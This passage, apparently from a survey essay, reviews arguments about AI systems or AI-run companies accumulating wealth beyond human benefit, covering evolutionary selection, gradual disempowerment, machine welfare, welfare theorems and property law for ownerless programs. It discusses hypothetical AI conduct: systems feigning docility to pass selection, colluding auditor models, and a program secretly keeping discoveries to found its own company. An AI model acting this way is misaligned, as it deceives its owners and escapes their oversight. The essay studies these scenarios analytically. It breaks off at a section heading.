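Ely and Szentes borrow their idea of stability from evolutionary biology, and researchers separately disagree about how well biology applies to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that competition between companies and between armies would favour selfish, power-seeking AI. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Natural selection in the minimal sense needs only variation, inheritance, and some variants leaving more descendants than others. Dog breeding meets these conditions but has produced mostly gentle dogs, because people kill dogs that bite or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich therefore treat AI as domesticated as long as humans decide which systems to build, approve and release. They point out, for example, that GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5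 by competing in the wild.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would already have to be somewhat selfish to do this, so the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For selection to create that selfishness, the trait would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and acting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

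Ely and Szentes offer a possible reason. The firms in their model are also breeders, since they decide how much power each machine gets. A breeder can select against biting because bites are obvious, but the fault that spreads among the machines is too slight for the firms to see. However, the model depends on each machine copying its code faithfully to the next. Boudry and Friederich point out that real AI developers borrow improvements from one another and make large redesigns, which mixes the lines of descent. A slight fault is much less likely to survive a redesign than to survive faithful copying.

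In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same article, Boudry (2025) argues that market competition needn't produce dangerous AI either. He cites aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer because passengers insist on it. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. However, while passengers notice plane crashes, shareholders may not notice a company reinvesting slightly more than it should, and some would welcome it.

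The reply has a bigger gap when applied to ownership, because the breeder need not be a person. A company run by software would presumably choose its own software suppliers. Boudry and Friederich themselves think that advanced AI might plan its own development according to explicit criteria. That wouldn't be blind selection, so it might not produce the traits of a wild animal, but the criteria wouldn't necessarily favour shareholders.

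Biologists took up the question in 2026. In a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. In an announcement by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller says he expects evolving AI systems to be "particularly hard to control". Boudry accepts the distinction in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), but thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest. In July he also replied in the journal that published their paper, with *Domesticated, not feral* (listed in prior probability's *Is evolvable AI a threat?*). Both sides agree that AI that reproduces outside human control would be dangerous, but disagree about how close it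 is. Maxwell's self-copying file-storage program would be a small step toward such AI.

### The landowners' precedent

Some pessimists argue from history. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats held much of Europe's capital and dominated its politics. Within two centuries industrialists had overtaken them, in some countries quite peacefully. If human shareholders come to live off an economy that machines run, the machines might overtake them in the same way.

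Part of the argument is that wealth changes form. Owning fields didn't give anyone a stake in railways or steelworks, and owning today's companies may not give anyone a stake in whatever replaces them. An index fund, which buys a slice of every company on a stock exchange, would help, but the fastest-growing companies are often private at first, and some never need outside money. Owners also don't capture all the value their capital makes possible. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could charge nearly all of it in rent, but had little idea what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept what it earned above the rent. If even 1 per cent of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Managers also know more about a company than its investors do, which is Berle and Means's point again, and that gap would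 presumably widen if the managers thought much faster than people.

The arithmetic of the leak is correct, but the industrialists were people who could legally own factories. Today, value that leaks to an AI system belongs to whoever owns the system, so the original shareholders lose it to other people. The history therefore shows how some people could lose wealth to others. It would apply to machines only if the law let them hold property, or if their owners disappeared or couldn't access the money.

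Aristocrats could stay rich as their share shrank because, as in the saving race, a group's wealth can grow for a long time while its share of the total falls. The Grosvenor family, whose fields on the edge of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in Britain. The aristocracy mostly lost the power to run the country.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control across all of society at once. People influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but also because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey the law without being forced to. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you have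 earned the money to pay for it. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it.

AI could gradually reduce institutions' dependence on people even if no system seeks power. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly and loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. Companies that profit from automation spend some of the money on influencing the law, which makes the state less likely to intervene. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but have less and less say in decisions, from a severe one, in which they can't meet their basic needs.

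These mechanisms are plausible, but no one has modeled how strong they are. That depends on how much of people's influence comes from institutions needing them and how much from deliberate control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who traced responsive government back to rulers' need for taxes and soldiers. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work and don't fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. But workers also have reasons to support this spending, since many have retired parents and most expect to retire themselves. Pensioners therefore show that voting can protect a group the economy doesn't need in a society that still needs most people, but no society has tested whether it would work if everyone were retired.

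Owners depend on the state because shares are worth having only as long as courts uphold them. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to side with shareholders against a very productive company. This is an extra step in the argument, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons for it but do not demonstrate it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. But if people with no income stopped buying things, or voters blocked new data centres, progress could slow while people still had the means to take back control. People could also start losing influence earlier, before machines can do anything alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, expects people to compete first with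 teams of humans and AI. If such teams win business while their work reflects human values less well, important work drifts away from what people want. This can happen even with a person in every team, because a manager can be formally in charge and still sign whatever the assistant drafts.

### Control by a few people

Economists who study power tend to worry more about losing control to other people than to machines. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes what he calls a tail risk, in which a small elite ends up in control. In his scenario, governments desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals give AI companies their own legal regime. The companies absorb energy, logistics and other industries and become part of the national security apparatus. They can then punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI.

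Two further mechanisms make this worse. Once capital no longer needs labour, the elite has no reason to pay for public education or a basic income. People who expect AI to outcompete them also stop learning skills, so their productivity falls. Carvalho thinks this decline matters because comparisons between AI and humans usually assume that human ability stays fixed. He also warns that GDP could shrink dramatically.

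Carvalho acknowledges that the concentration of companies depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leaders, and he regards competition policy as a critical remedy. The other mechanisms don't depend on that difficulty. His account and *Gradual Disempowerment* both start from the end of mutual dependence, but the outcomes they describe need different safeguards. In Carvalho's scenario, very few people hold both title and control, and the wealth still serves their purposes. Requiring a human to approve every large decision would do nothing to prevent this.

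### Advisers, auditors and dividends

Owners who can't follow what an AI-run company is doing could use another AI system to check it, much as shareholders rely on auditors. Even an imperfect check would probably help, because better measurement makes the drift far slower in the Ely and Szentes model. But an owner could come to depend on that system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk gains power over events as its user stops second-guessing it. The system's answers affect how quickly this happens. It is therefore not enough to check at launch that no single answer can do much harm, because the user's trust will have changed a year later.

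As a precaution, owners could hire several advisers from competing developers, but the advisers might collude. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, and cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. The parallel is loose, because sellers profit from high prices, while advisers would need some reward for going easy on a company they audit. Advisers are more likely to fail because they were trained on similar data and miss the same things. Owners could test for this by planting false accounts and seeing which advisers catch them.

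Shareholders have also done well for centuries while knowing very little about operations. The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, gave ordinary investors almost no say and could take more than a year to hear from its ships. It paid no dividend until 1610, after investors complained, and the first one came in spices. It then paid dividends for most of the next century and a half. Most shareholders care about the money, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

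How reliably shareholders get paid seems to depend on the law. In 2000 Rafael La Porta and colleagues compared about 4,000 companies in 33 countries and found that dividends were higher where the law gave small shareholders better protection. The managers of those companies also had their own reasons to pay. Many held shares, most expected to need investors' money again, and they could go to prison for stealing it. Perhaps none of these reasons would apply to an AI-run company that funded its own growth.

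## Ethical arguments about whose benefit counts

Suppose an AI-run company never pays a dividend. It spends all its income on data centres and power stations, sells only to companies like itself and pays no tax. People who call this a waste may mean that nobody benefits, that no human benefits, or that humans had a right to benefit and didn't.

Ordinary cases show that these are different. If a thief spends your savings on a holiday, a human has benefited, but you have lost something you had a right to. If you bury the savings and die without telling anyone where, nobody has violated your rights and nobody has benefited. If you leave them to feed stray cats, most of the benefit goes to cats. The last step in the argument, that machine wealth would serve no human purpose, is only about human benefit, so showing that such wealth is wasted would take a further argument.

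### An economy with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known picture of total waste in his book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a society with technology far beyond ours in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally, and calls it a "Disneyland with no children". *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a blog post about the passage, describes a setting in which huge numbers of digital minds compete for work and can edit themselves. A mind that spends effort on anything unproductive loses out to one that doesn't, so love, art and hobbies disappear. Bostrom worries that consciousness might disappear too. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, adds that minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they become less distinct as individuals.

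Competition removes a trait only if the trait uses resources and brings too little benefit in return. If consciousness is part of how a mind perceives and plans, as its apparent spread among animals suggests, removing it would produce a worse worker. If certain kinds of computation produce consciousness without using extra resources, nobody gains by removing it. Bostrom's mechanism requires that consciousness use resources a rival could save, and nobody knows whether it does. Machines might also never be conscious, in which case competition would have nothing to remove.

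Even if machines feel nothing, an economy is empty only if people are gone too. In the saving race described earlier, people consume nearly a thousand times as much as they did at the start by the time machines own half of all wealth. Suppose each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People have then had about ten doublings, and taking over the machines' half would give them one more, so leaving it with the machines wastes about a tenth as much welfare as people have already gained. The waste would be much larger if the wealth could have supported many more people, or gone to those who started with nothing.

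### Can a machine benefit from anything?

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to benefit. Hedonists count pleasure and pain, desire theorists count getting what you want, and objective-list theorists count goods such as knowledge and friendship. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that leading theories of wellbeing, combined with a wide range of theories of mental states, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing, though they don't claim to have proved it. Fanciullo, in *Are current AI systems capable of well-being?* (2025), replies that the leading versions of all three approaches don't imply this. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, defends consciousness, or more exactly sentience (the capacity to feel), as a requirement for wellbeing.

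The desire theory matters most for machine wealth. An investment program that aims to increase its assets gets what it "wants" every time it reinvests. If that is a benefit, a company that hoards forever wastes nothing, because it benefits from its hoard. Such desires are easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give the example of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist. They also warn that some ways of giving everyone's preferences equal weight would treat a digital thermostat like a complex mind.

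Korinek's test for absorbing output was similarly easy to meet, since something only had to behave as if it were pursuing a goal. That works for national accounts. But if the same test decided who benefits, machine wealth could almost never count as wasted, which is a good reason to require more than goal-directed behaviour. Veit and his opponents disagree about whether the additional requirement has to be consciousness.

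### Beings that gain more from every unit

If machines can benefit, they might benefit far more than people do from the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a super-beneficiary. Robert Nozick earlier called it a "utility monster". Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, seems to require sacrificing everyone to such a creature if it gains enough from their sacrifice.

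Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Some follow from ordinary features of software. Digital minds could be copied quickly, cost little to maintain, and perhaps live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a person alive for a month can run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Other routes are more speculative. Evolution may have made our pains stronger than our pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal does as much good. An engineer wouldn't have to build the same imbalance into a digital mind.

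"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" notes that a simple utilitarian view implies that once there are digital minds that benefit far more from resources than people do, we ought to give them everything and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful. Many other moral views don't require people to give away what they own, and don't let anyone else take it. But digital minds could also undermine ordinary public policies such as a universal basic income. Suppose a program pays 100 people $20,000 a year each, for a total of $2 million, and a digital mind costs $100 a year to run. If digital minds qualify on equal terms, they can copy themselves until there are 20,000 recipients. Everyone then gets $100 a year, which is enough to run a digital mind but leaves a person to starve. If the copies can vote, they also control the budget because they far outnumber people.

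Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what rules we would accept for ourselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably make parents post a bond for each child or limit the number of permits. If people could clone themselves, the clones might have to share one vote. Similar rules for digital minds needn't be discriminatory. Shulman and Bostrom are more wary of favouring humans simply for being human, because people have used the same kind of argument to defend racial oppression. Appealing to community doesn't clearly justify that preference, because we may have closer ties to an AI assistant than to a stranger on another continent.

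Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent, a loss of almost nothing to a utilitarian. They think people might find it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the economy would be astronomically larger. Whether they are right depends partly on how much larger. In the saving race, total wealth has grown about 1,950-fold when machines reach half of it, and 0.01 per cent of that is less than a fifth of what people have today. People who agreed to a fixed 0.01 per cent that early would give up most of what they have. After millionfold growth, the same share would be 100 times what people have today. That would be only a third as good as having everything if each doubling of wealth is worth the same, but it could be 99 per cent as good if extra wealth hardly matters once people are rich.

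Shulman and Bostrom think the bargain would be harder to keep than to describe, because digital minds would outnumber people. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold human property rights. This amounts to manufacturing consent, which many people would find disturbing if parents did it to children. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences anyway.

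On one view, morality requires us to make existing people happy but not to create more happy people. We would then have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and might have a duty not to if they would harm those already alive. But a strict version of this view gives us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it. Milder versions give existing people extra weight while still counting everyone else.

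### Losing dominance peacefully

Some advocates of legal freedom for AI systems distinguish between violent and peaceful ways for humans to lose their dominance. In the violent case, machines kill people or steal their wealth. In the peaceful case, people keep their rights and may even get richer, while their share of wealth and influence becomes very small. We let children grow up, get rich and run the country, and these advocates see no reason to refuse the same freedom to a machine with a similar mind. Their argument doesn't depend on machines benefiting more than people do. They compare training an AI system to want only what its owner wants with genetically engineering a child to be a willing servant.

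If a machine really has such a mind, the fact that it runs on silicon is not a valid objection. But the peaceful category is too broad, because it includes machines legally outbidding people for farmland, which may leave people hungry. To exclude this case also, advocates would have to guarantee people something regardless of what they can earn.

It is also unclear how free machines would become rich. People start with all the wealth, so a machine would have to earn its share or receive it as a gift. But if machines multiply until their earnings only just cover their upkeep, as in Korinek's model, they will have nothing to save. Advocates reply that AI workers might stay scarce for a while, or that regulation might keep them so. Legal freedom could still produce many self-supporting machines, very few of which own much.

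### What the welfare theorems leave open

Economists have two theorems about when markets serve people well, and both take for granted whose welfare counts. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. By the first welfare theorem, competitive markets reach such an allocation if everything that affects welfare has a price, nobody can influence prices, and everyone would always prefer some slightly different bundle of goods to the one they have.

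The proof starts with any alternative that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who prefers their share of it couldn't have afforded that share, or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's share costs at least as much as what they have. At those prices, the alternative therefore costs more in total than anything the economy can produce, so it is impossible.

Suppose a machine owns part of an economy whose output is worth 100, and it hoards 60 while people receive 40. Giving people all 100 would cost more than they can afford, as in the proof, but no more than the economy produces. The proof therefore fails, and the hoard can be wasteful, unless the machine has welfare and counts as one of the people. In that case, taking its 60 would make it worse off, so the allocation may be efficient.

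Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds this choice into the theorem. Before trading starts, each AI system gets one of four statuses:

- a tool, which has no welfare;
- a delegate, which acts for someone else;
- an agent, whose welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions;
- a welfare subject, whose welfare counts on moral grounds such as sentience.

Perrier also requires that anyone who manipulates other people's preferences either pay for it or be subject to rules, and that buyers can verify what they are getting. Under these conditions and a few technical ones, the market outcome is efficient for those who count. Perrier notes that the same outcome may be inefficient under a different assignment of who counts. If every machine is a tool, the rights that matter to people stay fixed, and verification is complete, the result is the ordinary theorem.

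None of the four statuses fits a machine that decides for itself and feels nothing. Perrier's agents have welfare by definition, and delegates must act for someone. Technology fixes what a tool holds, so the theorem doesn't cover giving the tool's hoard to people. Perrier accepts that a system can act autonomously without welfare, so a fifth status would fit the paper's approach. But the example of the hoarded 60 suggests that the theorem wouldn't hold for it.

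The delegate status fits an AI-run company with human shareholders, and Perrier gives a useful bound for this case. If the software's objective never differs from a shareholder's welfare by more than 5 points on a common scale, then letting the software choose within the shareholder's budget leaves the shareholder at most 10 points worse off than the best choice would. Using the bound requires someone to be able to measure how far the objective and the shareholder's welfare differ.

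Under the second welfare theorem, a government can reach any efficient allocation by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets, provided that people prefer mixtures of goods to extremes and production has no economies of scale. This is the theoretical case for letting machines produce whatever they can and then sharing the proceeds.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Perrier (2026) lists seven conditions that the standard proof needs in an economy with superintelligent AI. Some would be hard to meet. The list of those who count has to stay fixed, but a machine could copy itself after the government has paid the transfers and before anyone trades. A system may want different things in different contexts, so someone has to decide which of its preferences count. And some rights have no equivalent in goods. If no amount of electricity could make up for losing the right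 not to be deleted, the government would have to protect that right directly. Perrier shows that the standard method of proof needs these conditions, but doesn't rule out other methods.

If all machines are tools, most of these difficulties disappear, though a machine could still manipulate people. The theorem also assumes that the government can collect the transfers, which it might be unable to do if only the software can move the money.

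### If nobody can tell

Perrier takes no position on whether AI systems have welfare, and governments may have to decide who can own what before anyone knows the answer. In the table, machines keep their wealth permanently and people get nothing from it.

| Claim | If machines feel nothing | If machines are conscious | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wealth serves no human purpose | True | True | True |
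| The wealth is wasted | True, unless getting what you "want" is enough to benefit | False if it improves their lives | Unknown |
| Taking it for people wrongs no machine | True, with the same exception | Often false | Unknown |
| People may keep what they already own | True | True on many views, but not on a simple utilitarian one | True on many views |

Someone who wants to maximise expected wellbeing can't ignore machines just because they probably feel nothing. If the same energy could support 120 times as much digital life as human life, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the machines are conscious and have lives as good as ours, then using the energy for machines gives 1.2 times the expected benefit of using it for people. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar uncertainty, about whether creating happy minds is good at all. They think it more plausible to set aside at least some resources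 for existing humans, even if using everything for digital minds would probably be better.

A system's statements about itself may not help much in deciding whether it has feelings. A company can train a system to plead convincingly for its rights whether or not it feels anything, and a company that profits from owning the system has a reason to train it to deny having feelings.

If a government protects machines from cruelty and later finds that they feel nothing, it has lost some money. But if it has also given them permanent title to most of the economy, it may be unable to get the assets back. This is a reason to protect machines before letting them own anything, much as the law protects animals from cruelty without letting them hold property. Treating conscious machines as if they felt nothing would also do harm that can't be undone, because no later reform would help those that their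 owners had already deleted. And if machines turn out to have minds as capable as an adult human's, the protection we give animals would be too little. Delaying machine ownership is therefore easier to defend if researchers use the time to find out whether machines are conscious.

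## What property law says about assets held by software

Under current law, software is like an animal in that people can own it but it can't own anything. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that wherever lawmakers or courts have addressed the legal status of AI systems, they have classified them as objects.

Only legal persons can hold title, so whatever a program acquires belongs to someone else, just as the coins in a vending machine belong to the machine's owner. If a known person launched a program that has $50,000 in its account, that person ordinarily owns the money and owes any tax on it. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, because a legal agent has to be a person. Those people can still be bound by contracts their programs make. Under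 the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a valid contract even if nobody reviewed what they did.

### Rights that come separately

Lawyers often describe legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties, because a legislature can grant some without the rest. A child can own savings but can get out of most contracts. A company can own property, but it can't vote or marry. In ancient Rome, slaves could run businesses with money set aside for them, though the money legally belonged to their masters.

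A legislature could also give software only some of the rights and duties of a legal person. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for damage they caused. The Commission never proposed it. That duty is hard to separate from the right to own property, since a robot that owns nothing can't pay damages unless somebody insures it. Some US states have since passed laws ruling out AI personhood.

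In a 2015 case about chimpanzees, a New York judge called legal personhood "all-or-nothing", rejecting the view that an entity can have some of a person's rights without the rest. Alexander and colleagues take a position in between, with two kinds of legal person that can't be mixed. The law creates companies and similar bodies, so a legislature can choose their rights and later take those rights away. Human beings exist independently of the law, which recognises rights of theirs that it can't simply withdraw.

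The first kind can include much more than companies. Some countries have made rivers legal persons, and in 1925 the Privy Council, then the highest court for British India, accepted that a Hindu idol could sue and be sued. In each case, though, particular people act for the river or the idol. Alexander and colleagues think today's AI systems should remain objects, but tentatively favour recognising some future systems as persons of the second kind if they become sufficiently like humans. A legislature that had created a company for a program could cap the company's assets or dissolve it, but would find it far harder to get the assets back if it had recognised the program as a person with rights of its own.

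### The cow and the calf

Fagan thinks old property rules can assign an owner to nearly any program without making the program a legal person. When a program's origin is known, he relies on accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. For example, the owner of a cow owns its calf, and the owner of a deposit owns the interest.

Fagan tests the rule on an invented company, Parent, Inc., which writes a program to look for gaps between patented inventions and suggest inventions to fill them. Parent tells the program to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the program keeps some of its discoveries, uses them to develop medical software, and sets up a company called Orphan, Inc. to sell it. Fagan points out that present law should prevent this, because an American corporation needs human directors. But if the law changed and Orphan could exist,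 he thinks Parent should own it.

Fagan admits that the comparison with a calf is loose, since a calf needs its mother, while a program can run far from its maker and have nothing in common with it. He finds a closer match in the rule for mixed goods, under which the product belongs to whoever supplied the more valuable input. Orphan did the searching and selling, but it could have done neither without the original program, which Parent wrote. The philosopher David Hume listed greater value among the reasons for treating one part of a thing as the main part, but he also listed a more separate and independent existence, which counts against Parent. Fagan settles the matter on economic grounds, arguing that a company would invest less in its programs if it expected to lose whatever they produced.

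That reasoning works best when the runaway program makes money. Fagan also suggests that Parent could be strictly liable for harm the program causes, even if it was careful. If Orphan's software injured patients, Parent would have a strong reason to keep quiet about where Orphan came from.

### Inventions that belong to nobody

Courts have heard an accession claim over a machine's output. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler owned an AI system called DABUS, which he said had devised a food container and a flashing emergency light by itself. He applied for British patents, naming DABUS as the inventor and claiming the patents for himself because he owned the machine. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (December 2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected his appeal because an inventor under the Patents Act 1977 has to be a person.

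Thaler argued that the inventions were the fruits of his machine, so he owned them as a farmer owns his cow's calf. The court replied that the doctrine of accession concerns new tangible property produced by existing tangible property, and found "no principled basis" for applying it to ideas for devices. This is a serious problem for the Parent example, at least in Britain, because the program's discoveries in that example are also ideas. It is less of a problem for money, because a program's owner doesn't usually need accession to claim what customers pay. The customers have contracted with the owner through the program.

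Thaler lost because he insisted that DABUS had made the inventions alone. The UK Supreme Court also observed that the outcome might well have been different if he had said he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Stephen Thaler therefore could not register a picture that listed his AI system as its only author. One reason was that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment the work exists, so under the statute "an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author". The judges added that this reason wasn't decisive by itself, because married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law stopped them from owning it. The decision therefore rests on the statute as a whole, which also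 refers to authors' lifespans, heirs, nationality and intentions.

Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine. The D.C. Circuit didn't consider this argument because he had given it up before the Copyright Office. On 2 March 2026, the US Supreme Court refused without comment to hear his appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The refusal leaves the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force but doesn't endorse its reasoning. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* stresses that the case covered only a work with no human author, so how much a person has to contribute is still open.

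Most other countries have also refused to grant patents that name DABUS as the inventor. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* mentions one exception, South Africa, which granted the patent without examining its substance. A German court accepted a compromise that named Thaler as the inventor who had "prompted" DABUS.

If nobody owns an invention, anybody can use it. When a machine invents something that can't be patented or kept secret, other people can benefit by copying it. But only one party can spend a given bitcoin, and if that party is a program with no owner, nobody else benefits from the coin until the program spends it.

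### Catching a program with no known owner

A program can lose its owner by accident, for example if it copies itself and the copy has no record of its origin. An owner can also hide deliberately and collect the profits through an anonymous cryptocurrency account. Cowen worries that ownerless agents would pay no tax, undercut both human workers and taxed software as a result, and multiply.

The size of the tax advantage depends on profit margins. Two programs that prepare tax returns might each have $1,000 of income and $900 of costs. The one with a corporate owner pays 21 per cent US federal tax on its $100 profit and keeps $79. The ownerless one, paying no tax, could charge 2.1 per cent less and also keep $79. That discount might win customers who see no other difference, but it isn't a huge advantage. The advantage would be smaller still over a company that reinvests most of its surplus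 and so has little profit to tax. Avoiding lawsuits could easily be worth more than avoiding tax to the person hiding.

Fagan would give an untraceable program to the first person who takes control of it, as the law generally does with wild animals. He makes an exception for a program found on servers that only one firm uses. That firm would get the program, much as a landowner gets bees that nest on the land. A cloud company that rents out servers would have no such claim, because it did nothing to attract the program and has no special reason to improve it. In that case, anyone could try to capture the program, and it would go to whoever first gained decrypted access, which is easy to verify.

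The race could be wasteful, since several teams might spend money trying to break into the same program. The winner might also go to prison, because US law makes it a crime to access many computers without authorisation. Fagan accepts that legislators would have to change the rules to allow captures. Writing that exception would be difficult, because an outsider can't always tell a program with no owner from one whose owner wants to stay private.

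Fagan proposes bounties for programs that would cost more to capture than they would earn. If breaking in cost $100,000 and the program would earn its captor only $60,000, nobody would try unless a government or charity added at least $40,000. He would also pay people to destroy malicious programs. He prefers bounties to making the government the owner by default. Under that rule, the government would own a program it couldn't control and, without rivals, would have little reason to hurry to capture it.

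However, the person who hid a program is best placed to catch it, since they may still have the key. They could avoid tax for years and then pose as a lucky finder. People might even release programs to collect the bounties for catching them. A rule excluding creators would be hard to enforce, because the scheme exists for programs whose creators nobody can identify.

Some software may be impossible for anyone to control exclusively, so a rule that rewards the first person to take exclusive control can't do much there. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mix people's cryptocurrency to conceal its origin. The developers had permanently given up the power to change some of these programs. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that those programs weren't property under the sanctions law, because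 nobody could own them or keep others from using them. The ruling was about the code and didn't make the coins inside it ownerless.

### When the state becomes the owner

Governments have rules for property that nobody claims. In the United States, escheat originally meant that land went to the state when its owner died without heirs. States now have similar laws for bank balances, shares and other financial assets. A bank that has lost contact with a customer for a set period, often three to five years, has to hand the money to the state, which usually lets the owner claim it later. Under *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965), the money goes to the state of the owner's last known address or, if there is no such address, to the state where the bank is incorporated. The second rule would probably cover an account opened for an untraceable program.

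Unclaimed-property laws work only if the state can order someone to hand over the property. The state can demand the agent's $50,000 from a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange, but if the only key is inside the program, no company can comply. A program that keeps paying for its servers might also delay the state's claim long after its owner has died. The model unclaimed-property law of 2016 counts an automatic payment that the owner authorised earlier as a sign that the owner is still interested.

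England has a similar doctrine called *bona vacantia*, Latin for ownerless goods. When a company is dissolved, anything it still owns passes to the Crown under the Companies Act 2006, or in some areas to one of two royal duchies. The Crown can refuse property that would cost more than it is worth. So if the English company behind a program were dissolved, its assets would immediately have a new legal owner, and the proceeds would normally become public revenue. This is an important objection to the claim that machine wealth would serve nobody, because when assets lose their last private owner, title tends to pass to a government, which can spend the money on people if it can get hold of it.

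A court can even settle title when no owner turns up. Alexander and colleagues explain that lawsuits "against" objects, such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), let a court issue a ruling that binds everyone with an interest in the goods, without making the objects legal persons. In 2020, American prosecutors brought such a case against about 69,370 bitcoins that a hacker had taken from Silk Road, an online drug market. The prosecutors had the coins only because the hacker had agreed to surrender them.

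### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that software can already get most of the benefits of legal personality by controlling a company that nobody owns. He proposed a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners are called members. Its internal rules are largely whatever its operating agreement provides. The method has four steps:

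1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. The person resigns, and the company has no members.

The company is a legal person, so it has title to the money. The program controls the company, and no human has a right to the profits. If this arrangement works, the program can control assets through the company without becoming a legal person itself.

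The last step is the doubtful one, because under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act lists grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement can't change, such as fraud and illegality, and Fagan notes that the 90-day rule isn't among them. On this reading, the founder can use the operating agreement to override the rule. New York allows 180 days, or any other period that the operating agreement sets.

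Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written about the legal status of autonomous systems, doubts with good reason that courts would accept this reading. The grace period makes sense as a way for a business to survive the death of its last owner. New York's clause, read in full, gives that owner's representative time to bring in a new member, which doesn't obviously permit the business to have no members forever. It is also unclear who could enforce or amend an agreement once no members are left. Bayern replied in 2019 that objections like these depart from the statutes as legislators wrote them.

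Another critic, the law professor Lynn LoPucki, agrees with Bayern about the law but finds the result alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people is greatest. He expects governments to struggle to stop them, because states compete to attract companies and a company can move to a more permissive state.

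Routine paperwork would be an obstacle, though perhaps only a temporary one. An American bank generally has to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, and the tax authority requires a named individual before issuing a tax number. The founder could meet both requirements before resigning. After that, the scheme would depend on nobody noticing that the records were out of date.

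No court appears to have ruled on a company whose last member left so that software could run it. If a judge ordered such a company to close, it would first have to pay its creditors. Because there would be no members to receive the rest, the remaining money would probably go to the state as unclaimed property. The scheme is harder to try with other kinds of company. American corporations need human directors, as Orphan's story showed, and every English company needs at least one.

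### Token holders, trustees and foundations

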